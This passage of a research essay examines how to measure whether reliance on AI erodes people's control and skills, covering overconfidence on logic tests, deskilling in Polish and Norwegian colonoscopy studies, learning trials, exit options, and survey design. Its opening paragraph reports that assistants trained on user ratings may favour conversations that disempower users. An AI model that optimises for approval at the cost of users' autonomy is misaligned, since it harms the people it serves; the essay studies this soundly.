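Companies can make the problem worse if they train assistants on such ratings, because users would be rewarding the conversations most likely to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented prompts, using a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Among the conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say whether the assistants, the users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

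### Overestimated test scores

It is easier to test whether people mistake a system's performance for their own when the questions have right answers. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had ChatGPT beside the questions and had to consult it at least once for each. Afterwards they estimated how many they had solved correctly. In a second experiment, the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

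| | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second experiment described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, AI raised people's scores, but they overestimated their results by about as much with it as without it. The headline therefore overstates that result. In the first experiment, which used a comparison group from an earlier study, a statistical model did find more overconfidence with AI.

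Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how many problems they would have solved without AI, and the answers are more relevant to Dev. The average estimate was 11.6, while the 3,543 people who had taken the test without AI in the earlier study averaged 9.5. If the two groups were equally able, participants overestimated their unaided score by about two points. They also overestimated AI's help, which they put at almost five points (16.5 − 11.6) when it was about 3.5.

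Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average ratings of 77 and 82 on a scale from 0 to 100. Most said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. People who knew more about the technology overestimated their scores slightly more.

Help from AI might make such misjudgements harder to correct. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that novices can usually see the weaknesses in essays they write unaided, but with AI they can produce essays that read like an expert's, because the system supplies part of the competence. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant and fluent answers also remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues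 that students may give high ratings to features of AI tutors that make them learn less, because smooth explanations feel like understanding.

None of this is direct evidence about control, because a test score measures performance, and a person can know that an assistant did most of the work and still feel in charge. But the experiments make it plausible that, before the service failed, Dev would have overestimated what he could do alone.

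### Objections

The reported gains may be real. Elif says she has more control because she does, as her contested bill shows. Some of the gains Beacock's participants described also had visible results, such as a repaired door or a higher salary, though the link to AI was the participants' own judgment. Researchers should check whether a group's members can now do more before concluding that the group's standards have fallen.

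A more serious objection is that the idea of adapted standards can be used to dismiss any report of having control. A researcher could believe Dev if he says he has no control, but conclude that he has merely got used to having little if he says he has plenty. The same reasoning would let the researcher overrule Ana, who has thought about her arrangement more carefully than the researcher has. The argument would then take away the say over their own lives that it is meant to protect for people like her.

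The premises do not justify that use. They show that people can lose control and still give a high answer, which makes the answer weaker evidence of control, but they give no reason to treat it as a sign of loss. A researcher needs a separate observation, such as Dev's two weeks without a budget, before discounting a high answer. Reports of loss need the same scrutiny. Someone who resents a new system at work may report less control than they have, and so may someone whose standards have risen, as Elif's have.

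Ratings did fall in some experiments. People felt less in control when an automated partner could act for them, and when they read about AI in British public offices. In the robot-arm study they felt less in control even though the arm took shorter paths, which counts against the third premise. But in these cases people could see or had just read about what had changed, and they gave their ratings within minutes, before their standards had time to adjust. So self-reports are probably more useful for sudden, visible losses than for slow ones, though this is still a conjecture because the experiments were too short to show whether ratings recovered.

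### Telling a real gain from a lowered standard

Researchers can ask people to rate their past control again by today's standard. Suppose Dev answered 6 five years ago. For his new rating of that time, the model gives 5 + 7 − 4 = 8, which is two points higher because his standard has fallen by two. For Elif, it gives 5 + 1 − 5 = 1, against the 4 she reported at the time, because her standard has risen by three. Comparing today's answers with these new ratings shows a fall of two points for Dev and a rise of five for Elif, which at least puts them in the right order. The method relies on memory, and Dev may remember those years as harder or easier than they were. It also doesn't remove the effect of convenience from the answers, so Dev's loss still looks smaller than it is and Elif's gain looks larger.

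An experiment could separate convenience from control by independently varying an assistant's speed and whether it follows the user's rules. If ratings of control rose with speed even when the assistant ignored the rules, that would confirm the third premise. If the ratings depended only on whether it followed the rules, people would be better judges of their control than the argument assumes. The experiment should run for months and collect ratings repeatedly, since a difference that is obvious in the first week may disappear once people are used to the assistant.

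For Carla, new information would be more useful. Researchers could show her what her lists leave out and how the system composes them, then ask again how much control she has over what she watches. If her answer stayed the same, there would be less reason to doubt it. If it dropped sharply, her earlier answer probably depended on not knowing about the alternatives. Researchers would have to choose the alternatives carefully, because a selection designed to impress her would only replace the system's influence with theirs.

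Elster offers a test for cases like Dev's. He argues that a want can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to do otherwise. He also argues that wants which adapted to a restriction tend to change back when it is lifted, while wants that come from learning tend to last. Someone could therefore help Dev relearn budgeting until he can manage a few months of bills alone, and then let him choose. If he hands the work back to the assistant, knowing that he could keep it, his satisfaction is much better evidence that he has delegated. If he keeps the budget and is shocked at how little he used to understand, his earlier contentment had probably adapted to the restriction. However, the test changes Dev, because by the end he would have regained much of what he had lost.

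## Performance without AI as a measure of exit options

Elster's test works only once Dev can run a budget himself, and researchers can measure that directly by checking how well he budgets without the assistant. Fallback capability is how well a person can do a task or make a decision without the AI system. It matters even to people who never intend to give the system up, because being able to leave an arrangement gives a person a say in it.

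### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm or organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). A complaint carries more weight if the firm knows the person could go elsewhere. If Ana objects that her assistant has begun to favour one insurer, the company has a reason to listen, because she has already taken one contract back. Dev can send the same complaint, but a company that knew his position could safely ignore it.

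Exit does not always help the people who stay. Hirschman also warned that the most demanding customers may leave first, after which they no longer complain to the provider. A declining service that lost all its customers like Ana would be left with those like Dev, who are the least likely to notice the decline.

To have an exit option, a person needs enough skill to do the task or to judge whoever does it instead. They also need an available alternative, such as another provider, a relative, a paid adviser or doing the job by hand. And they must be able to bear the burden of switching, including the money, the time and the mistakes people make while they adjust. Dev lacks the skill. The insurance clerk whose manager insists on the AI tool has the skill but no alternative. Someone with ten years of records locked in one app may have both and still find the move too burdensome. When any of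 the three is missing, the person depends more on the provider's goodwill, which is the dependence that worried Pettit.

### The gap and the fall

Suppose a person takes a test of household budgeting with an AI system and again without it. Then

gap = score with AI − score without AI

erosion = earlier score without AI − present score without AI

The gap shows how much the system adds today. Only the fall in the unassisted score shows that the person has lost something, and then only if it lasts. Dev and his sister, who was never good with money, illustrate the difference with invented scores out of 100:

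| | With AI, now | Without AI, now | Without AI, five years ago | Gap | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 90 | 55 | 70 | 35 | 15 |
| Dev's sister | 90 | 55 | 55 | 35 | 0 |

A company that tested them both this year would get identical results. The gap between assisted and unassisted scores also changes when only the software improves. If a better assistant raised Dev's assisted score to 95, his gap would grow to 40 even though he had lost no more skill.

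Students and trainees may have no earlier score to compare with. If they never learn a skill because an AI system did the work, researchers can detect this only by comparing them with similar people who learned without the system. Most experiments on AI and skill measure this kind of shortfall in learning, which is easier to produce in a short experiment than the loss of a skill someone has had for years.

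### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after.

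| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the software was introduced, the gap between examinations with and without it was only 2.9 points. A hospital that compared only those examinations would have concluded that the software helped, and would have missed a fall about twice as large as the gap. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier randomised trials made AI look better than it is in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group were also using AI on other days.

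The study wasn't randomised and other things changed at the same time, so it can't establish that the software caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points to this workload as a possible explanation. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, which would be expected if those early figures were partly luck. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the average number of advanced adenomas stayed the same.

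Patients also differed between the periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler indicator that doesn't need laboratory results.

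| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced group's apparent gain of 4.4 points almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination, because the doctors who found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later examinations.

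They attribute the contrast with Poland to timing. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians worked without it for months. If that explanation is right, the Polish doctors' performance fell because of a habit that wears off, and a temporary fall would not count as erosion. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their results.

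The Norwegian trial is also less conclusive than "no change" suggests. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The doctors also kept gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

Other studies tend to support the Norwegian result. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software later did better on their own than conventionally trained doctors, though the study had only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence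 on whether doctors keep their skills except the Polish study, so it evidently missed the Norwegian trial. So far, one study has found a worrying result for experienced doctors, and better-designed work has not reproduced it.

### Mathematics, programming and fractions

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers could assign people at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) reports a trial at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

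KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports a trial in which students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as those without AI. The practice results were therefore a poor guide to what students had learned. The trial doesn't show that anyone lost a skill, because the students were still learning the material. But someone who never learns to do a task has no more of an option to do it without AI than someone who has forgotten how.

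In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used, and let half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster and scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with roughly 65% for the others. (The paper gives the difference as 17%, but the 4.15 points it reports on a 27-point quiz come to about 15%.) The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check what an AI system has written. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so any bias would probably be against this finding.

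Screen recordings showed that scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the answer scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

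*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online experiments. Participants worked through fraction or reading problems with or without a chatbot that already had the solutions. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so skipping shows how soon people gave up.

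| | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, which excluded 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, because the chatbot helped weak participants reach the cutoff. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test at the start. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in problems skipped was no longer statistically significant. Of those with the chatbot, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved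 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

Whether people give up early matters as much to exit as their skill does. Someone who could work out a budget, but expects an answer in seconds and stops when it doesn't come, is unlikely to go back to budgeting without AI. But Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately after about ten minutes of chatbot use, and they acknowledge that the effect may fade within hours.

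At least one trial found a gain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts kept their gains, while those who had it write text for them lost theirs when they no longer had access. Across these studies, a record of what someone asks AI for might predict what they can do alone better than a record of how much they use it, which would predict little. However, only the Turkish trial, with its hint-giving version, assigned people to a particular kind of help.

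### Pilots and scheduled practice

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The autopilot flies most of a typical journey, but the crew must be able to take over if it disconnects. Pilots therefore return regularly to a simulator, where examiners simulate failures and watch them fly by hand. Those who don't meet the standard train again before they go back to work.

This practice has several strengths as a measure. Examiners observe the skill directly, repeat the test on a schedule, and focus on the rare situations in which the pilot would need it. They also judge against a fixed standard, so a pilot whose skills have declined doesn't pass just because other pilots' skills have declined too. But pilots know the test date and can prepare, whereas a real failure comes without notice, as Dev's did. Airlines bear the cost of testing because passengers' lives depend on it. Nobody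 has a similar reason to check whether Dev can pay his rent without AI, and an AI provider has some reason not to.

### People who will not work without AI

People must agree to be tested without AI, and some no longer do. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer on their tasks with AI tools in early 2025. That August, it began a larger study with newer tools, again randomly assigning whether programmers could use AI for each task. By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because significantly more programmers were declining to take part, as they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026).

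The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes a study of 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, in which 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The post also mentions lower pay for taking part, which may explain some of the refusals.

Refusal to work without AI shows what people want, which makes it weak evidence that they have lost their exit options. A removal firm would refuse to work without a van, even though its staff can still carry boxes. METR's programmers may likewise have been able to write the code unaided but unwilling to spend a day on what now takes an hour. Researchers could distinguish inability from unwillingness by raising the payment. Someone who would do the task unaided for twice the fee still has an exit, at a known price, while someone who could not finish it for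 any fee has lost the skill.

Refusals also distort every other measure of fallback capability. METR expects its estimate of the speed gain to be too low because the people who gain most from AI stay away. In a skills survey, the error would hide a loss of skill. Suppose that, of 100 people, 70 would score 60 without AI and 30 would score 40, so the true average is 54. If 20 of the weaker group refuse to take the test, the rest average 57.5. If everyone had taken the test five years earlier and averaged 57, the survey would show a slight improvement when the group had lost three points. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate beside the score, and offer to pay enough that few people refuse.

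Others agree to work without AI and use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work alone used an AI assistant. In the second, after clearer warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. People doing paid online tasks have a reason to finish quickly, so their use of AI is weak evidence of dependence. But a remote test without such checks would show little about how people perform without AI.

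### What people would accept to give up a service

Economists value online services by asking people how much money they would want to go without one for a period such as a month. To encourage honest answers, researchers can draw an offer at random. Anyone whose stated price is at or below the offer receives that amount and gives up the service, and everyone else keeps it. Naming too high a price then risks missing an offer the person would have accepted.

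The price measures the cost of leaving, which is one of the three things exit needs. In simplified form,

price = value of having the service − value of the best alternative

The invented figures below are in euros per month:

| | Having the service | Best alternative | Price to give it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Dev, when the assistant was new | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Dev, now | 100 | 30 | 70 |
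| Elif | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Dev's price has nearly tripled, although the service has not improved, because his alternative has got worse. Someone who looked only at prices could conclude that the service had become more valuable to him. Elif's price is just as high, but it has been since the first day, because without the system she would go back to signing what her relatives put in front of her. A high price therefore doesn't show whether a service has helped someone or their alternative has got worse. A rising price is more informative if the service has stayed the same, but software seldom does.

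Researchers could ask how much money Dev would want to give up his present assistant while remaining free to use a rival, and then how much he would want to give up all such assistants. If he answered 5 euros and 70 euros, he could easily switch companies but would find it hard to do without an assistant. If he answered 65 and 70, he would find it hard even to switch companies. These amounts also depend on income, because someone short of money may accept 20 euros for a loss that would do them real harm.

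### The calculator objection

Many people have forgotten long division since calculators became cheap, and they are hardly less in control of their lives. The critic can say that if Dev has forgotten how to budget because a machine does it well, scoring poorly at budgeting without the machine is no more worrying than scoring poorly at long division.

The objection is right about many skills. Losing a skill matters less when there are many reliable substitutes for it, as calculators are for arithmetic. If a person has a pocket calculator, a phone and a computer, and each is unavailable on one day in 100 for unrelated reasons, all three will be unavailable together on one day in a million. Three budgeting assistants give Dev much less protection if they all read his accounts through the same connection to his bank. If that connection fails on one day in 100, all three fail with it, and he is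 without help on three or four days a year. He is also worse off if a replacement assistant needs weeks to collect the information the old one had about him.

Reliability depends partly on whose interests the answers serve. Every calculator gives the same answer to a sum, and no manufacturer gains by distorting it. But a budget depends on what the person wants, and a provider may profit more from one answer than another. Dev needs enough skill to notice when an answer favors the provider, even if the assistant never fails. Liu and colleagues add that some skills that seem safe to hand over, such as fractions, are the basis for others, such as algebra, though this applies more to children than to Dev.

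The Polish doctors' results show why it is worth checking whether AI software makes up for the skill doctors lose. Their detection rate with the software, 25.3%, was no better than their rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but the result does not support the view that doctors can safely lose the skill.

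A test of fallback capability should therefore cover tasks where mistakes are serious and where substitutes are few, tend to fail together, or belong to companies with an interest in the answer. That would include Dev's budget but not long division, and probably not Ana's telephone tariffs.

### Dev and Ana without their assistants

Asking Dev what he could do alone would not be enough, since people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done. Researchers would have to give him a month's post and bank statements, switch off the assistant and see how he gets on. Scores for each part of the job are more useful than an average. With invented figures, Dev's fall from 70 to 55 might look like this:

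| | Five years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a bill | 75 | 75 |
| Making a payment | 75 | 75 |
| Comparing two offers | 60 | 60 |
| Listing what is due this month | 70 | 40 |
| Working out what he can afford | 70 | 25 |
| Average | 70 | 55 |

He has lost ground on the two parts he would need to manage his money if the service failed, even though his average of 55 might pass for adequate.

A test of Dev's performance without AI should still let him use a calculator, ring his bank or ask a friend, because an exit option only requires some workable alternative to his current assistant. If he had a sister who was good with money and glad to help, he would have an exit despite his score. Researchers could also give him an afternoon to move to a rival assistant and see whether the next month's bills are paid on time. If they are, he has an alternative provider, though he might still be unable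 to judge whether the new one serves him well.

Suppose Ana's score on comparing insurance offers also falls, from 70 to 62, because she has done it only once in years. On a single test, this looks like a milder form of Dev's problem, and counting every drop as erosion would wrongly record a loss for her. A second test after two weeks of practice would help separate the two cases. If Ana is back at 70, she was rusty and can take the work back whenever she wants, with a few evenings of practice. If Dev is still at 55, his loss is more serious, as his two weeks without the service already suggest. The Norwegian result is a reason to expect that some of what looks like lost skill will return quickly, which researchers would miss if they tested people only on the first day.

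Ana has already shown with her insurance that she can take a contract back from the AI, and researchers could also ask her to handle one electricity renewal herself. Dev could run his own budget for one month in every quarter, much as pilots go back to the simulator. This would give researchers a regular score.

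## What it takes to see a decline over time

Quarterly scores from Dev would show how one person is doing. To find out whether people in general are losing control of everyday decisions, researchers need comparable scores from many people over many years. They have to ask the same questions each time and start before the change they want to detect. It also helps to follow the same people and compare them with people who have not taken up AI systems.

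### Questions and baselines

Changing a survey question can shift the results in a way that looks like a trend. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes climbed gradually to about 10%. In November it asked about "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that use AI in marketing, administration or finance, which the old question did not cover. If a survey has to change a question, researchers can join the two series only if the survey uses both wordings for a while, as the ANES surveys did.

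A missing baseline is harder to repair, because nobody can interview people in the past. According to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT by 2025, so a study that starts now is too late to measure most of that age group before they used chatbots. It could still collect a baseline for later changes. For example, few shoppers have let a software agent buy anything for them, so researchers could record now how well people compare offers without one.

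### The comparison group

Suppose chatbot users' average rating of their control falls from 7.0 to 6.6 over three years, while non-users' falls from 6.8 to 6.6. Something that affected everyone, such as a recession, could explain a fall of 0.2, and researchers would attribute the other 0.2 to chatbots. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if neither had used a chatbot.

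That assumption is already doubtful. In February 2026, 61% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over, so comparing users with non-users largely means comparing young people with old ones. The group of non-users is also shrinking, as Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) shows.

Because people take up AI at different times, researchers can compare early users with people who have not started yet. But *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) points out that once everyone has started, no method that relies on a comparison group can estimate the effects in later periods. These designs also treat anyone who has started as permanently changed, which seems right for someone who would not regain lost skills by cancelling the service.

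de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, consider what to do when everyone has some exposure but in different amounts. Researchers can use people with almost no exposure as the comparison. If there are none, they can only calculate a range for the effect or make an assumption about how it varies. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that another 25% used them several times a week or less, and the lightest of these users might serve for a while. None of this helps with AI that organisations use on people. A benefits office that introduces an AI system usually does so for all its claimants, including those who have never opened a chatbot.

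Experiments can create a comparison group, but only if people agree to go without AI. METR's second study lost some programmers who were unwilling to do so, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR has suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It also considered having each person use AI for all tasks or none, but expects that this would put off more people and make effects harder to detect.

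Surveys could still show a fall in control after the last comparison group was gone, but researchers would find it much harder to establish that AI had caused it.

### How many people a survey needs

To detect a fall in an average, researchers have to distinguish it from the chance difference between two samples. The number of people they need in each of two independent surveys is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

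where d is the size of the fall in standard deviations. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a change when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. For a fall of 0.1 standard deviations,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570

If answers to a ten-step question about control have a standard deviation of 2 points, a fall of 0.1 standard deviations is a drop from 7.3 to 7.1, for example. Detecting a fall half that size takes four times as many people, or about 6,270 in each survey. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Two simple random samples of that size could detect a fall of about 0.055 standard deviations. Real samples need weighting, which makes the smallest detectable fall somewhat larger. If each sample contained 800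 people under 30, the smallest detectable fall in that group would be about 0.14 standard deviations, which would take seven years at a decline of 0.02 a year.

Following the same people reduces the number, because the lasting differences between them drop out of the comparison. The formula becomes

n = 2(1 − r)(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If r is 0.5, researchers need about 785 people and interview each of them twice, which makes 1,570 interviews instead of 3,140. If r is 0.75, they need about 390. The students who took the Sense of Agency Scale twice had correlations close to 0.75, but only two months had passed, and the figure would probably be lower after five years.

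Some people leave a panel (a group that researchers interview repeatedly). If three in ten leave before the second interview, researchers have to start with about 1,120 people to finish with 785. This only adds expense if the people who leave are typical of the panel. If people like Dev leave because they no longer deal with their own post, the remaining panel will seem more capable than the population. Panel members also grow older, so researchers have to keep adding young people. Someone who answers questions about their decisions every year may also start to take more care over them. Interviewing a fresh sample alongside the panel would help to reveal this effect.

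### Losses that vanish in the average

If one person in ten falls by a standard deviation and nobody else changes, the average falls by 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting that with two independent surveys takes 1,570 people in each. If another tenth gains as much, as Elif did, the average stays the same, and comparing averages can't detect the decline however large the samples are.

A panel allows researchers to count the people whose scores fell, but measurement error can make a score fall when the person has not changed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have really fallen by one standard deviation, the other 900 have not changed, and the correlation between the first and second scores of the 900 is 0.75 purely because of measurement error. About 50 of the 100 will show a fall of at least one standard deviation, but so will about 70 of the 900, so most of the people who seem to have lost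 control will not have lost any.

But errors go in both directions, so about 70 people will also seem to have gained a standard deviation. About 50 more people will seem to have lost that much than gained it, which is evidence of a real loss, though real gains elsewhere would hide some of it. A third interview would help identify who has really declined, because real falls are more likely to last than those caused by error.

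### Changes that imitate or hide a trend

The mix of people who answer can change over time. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with the conversations that Claude users chose to rate. In a survey, some respondents may also start letting a language model answer for them. Suppose people's own ratings of control fall from an average of 7.0 to 6.8, but by the second survey a fifth of respondents use a model, whose answers average 7.5. The survey average would then be 0.8 × 6.8 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 6.94, a fall of only 0.06 instead of 0.2.

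Researchers disagree about how often AI is used to answer online surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* found existing quality checks largely inadequate and recommends tracking keystrokes, asking about AI use and including open-ended attention checks. Restricting copying and pasting made the data from Mechanical Turk worse. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of chatbots so far, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings of an existential threat to online surveys are overstated. Both the study and the 2026 work have authors employed by Prolific, which has an interest in the answer, though an outside researcher called the study "rigorous". Even a low rate would matter if it rose between surveys, so interviewing part of each sample in person would be worthwhile.

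Words can also change meaning. Ben pressed the button to renew his insurance, so he may say he decided to renew it. If most people come to use "decide" this way, the share who say they decide will not fall, however little they read before agreeing. Researchers could detect the shift by including anchoring vignettes in every survey. People may also notice AI systems less often, which can make a rise in AI-made decisions look like a fall, as in the earlier misreporting example.

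Yount, Cheong and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement Properties of the Project-Level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index*, tested whether survey questions mean the same thing in different places. If they do, two women with the same agency should be equally likely to give a particular answer, wherever they live. Four of five questions about attitudes to partner violence passed this test in Bangladesh and Burkina Faso. But the questions on autonomy over income and on decisions about work fitted the statistical model poorly and were generally only weakly related to agency. Earlier studies they cite found that questions on household decisions were comparable over time, though those questions did not cover decisions made by software.

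Some decisions also stop existing. Suppose a survey lists ten everyday matters, including comparing electricity tariffs and planning routes, and a woman settles seven of them. Ten years later, software has taken over three of the seven, so her score on the original list has fallen from 70% to 40%. But if researchers have removed five of the six matters she doesn't settle, because hardly anyone handles them now, she settles four of the remaining five and her score has risen to 80%. Asking about purposes, such as how the home is heated or where the money goes, avoids some of this problem, because people will still have homes and money. Researchers will also need to add new matters, so they should report results for both the original list and the updated one.

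### Counting failures

With several indicators for each person, researchers can combine them into one figure. Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement*, proposed a method with two kinds of cut-off, one for each indicator and one for the number of indicators a person fails. OPHI's *Technical introduction to the AF Method*, from the Oxford research centre that Alkire directs, recommends it for empowerment as well as poverty, and the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index already uses it. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, set out the steps:

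1. Choose the indicators and collect all of them from the same people.
2. Set a cut-off for each indicator, below which a person fails it.
3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. A person's score is the total weight of the indicators they fail.
4. Set a second cut-off for the score. Count the people who reach it, and change everyone else's score to zero.
5. Multiply the share of people counted by their average score.

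The results below are invented. Each indicator has a weight of 0.25, and the second cut-off is 0.5, or two failures.

| | Catches planted errors | Looks beyond the options shown | Manages two weeks without the system | Has overruled or rejected a suggestion this year | Score | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.25 | No |
| Ben | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.75 | Yes |
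| Carla | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.50 | Yes |
| Dev | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1.00 | Yes |
| Elif | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0.25 | No |

Three of the five people are counted, and their average score is 0.75, so the index is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If Carla also stopped catching errors, the index would rise to 0.50, but the share of people counted would stay at 60%.

These verdicts depend on the second cut-off. If one failure were enough, the index would count Ana and Elif too, and if four were needed, it would count only Dev. Alkire and Foster's method leaves the cut-offs and weights to the user as value judgements. Here it was easy to pick a cut-off that gave the expected verdicts, but nobody knows the right verdicts for a real population in advance.

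The second cut-off also makes gradual decline harder to detect. If half the people who had passed every indicator began to fail one each, the index would not change. This is deliberate in a poverty measure, which should respond only to what happens to the poor. But a survey meant to detect early decline should also report the share of all people who fail each indicator, as Alkire and colleagues recommend for analysing change.

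The index measures how many people lack control now, whether or not they ever had it. Researchers could instead set the cut-off for the two-week test relative to each person's own earlier result, which requires a panel. Elif would then pass and Dev would fail.

### One index or several series

Publishing each indicator separately avoids arguments about weights, but it does not show whether the same people fail several of them. If 25% of people fail each of the four indicators, the same 25 people in every 100 might fail all four, or all 100 might fail one each. The four series would be identical in both cases, but the index would be 0.25 in the first and zero in the second.

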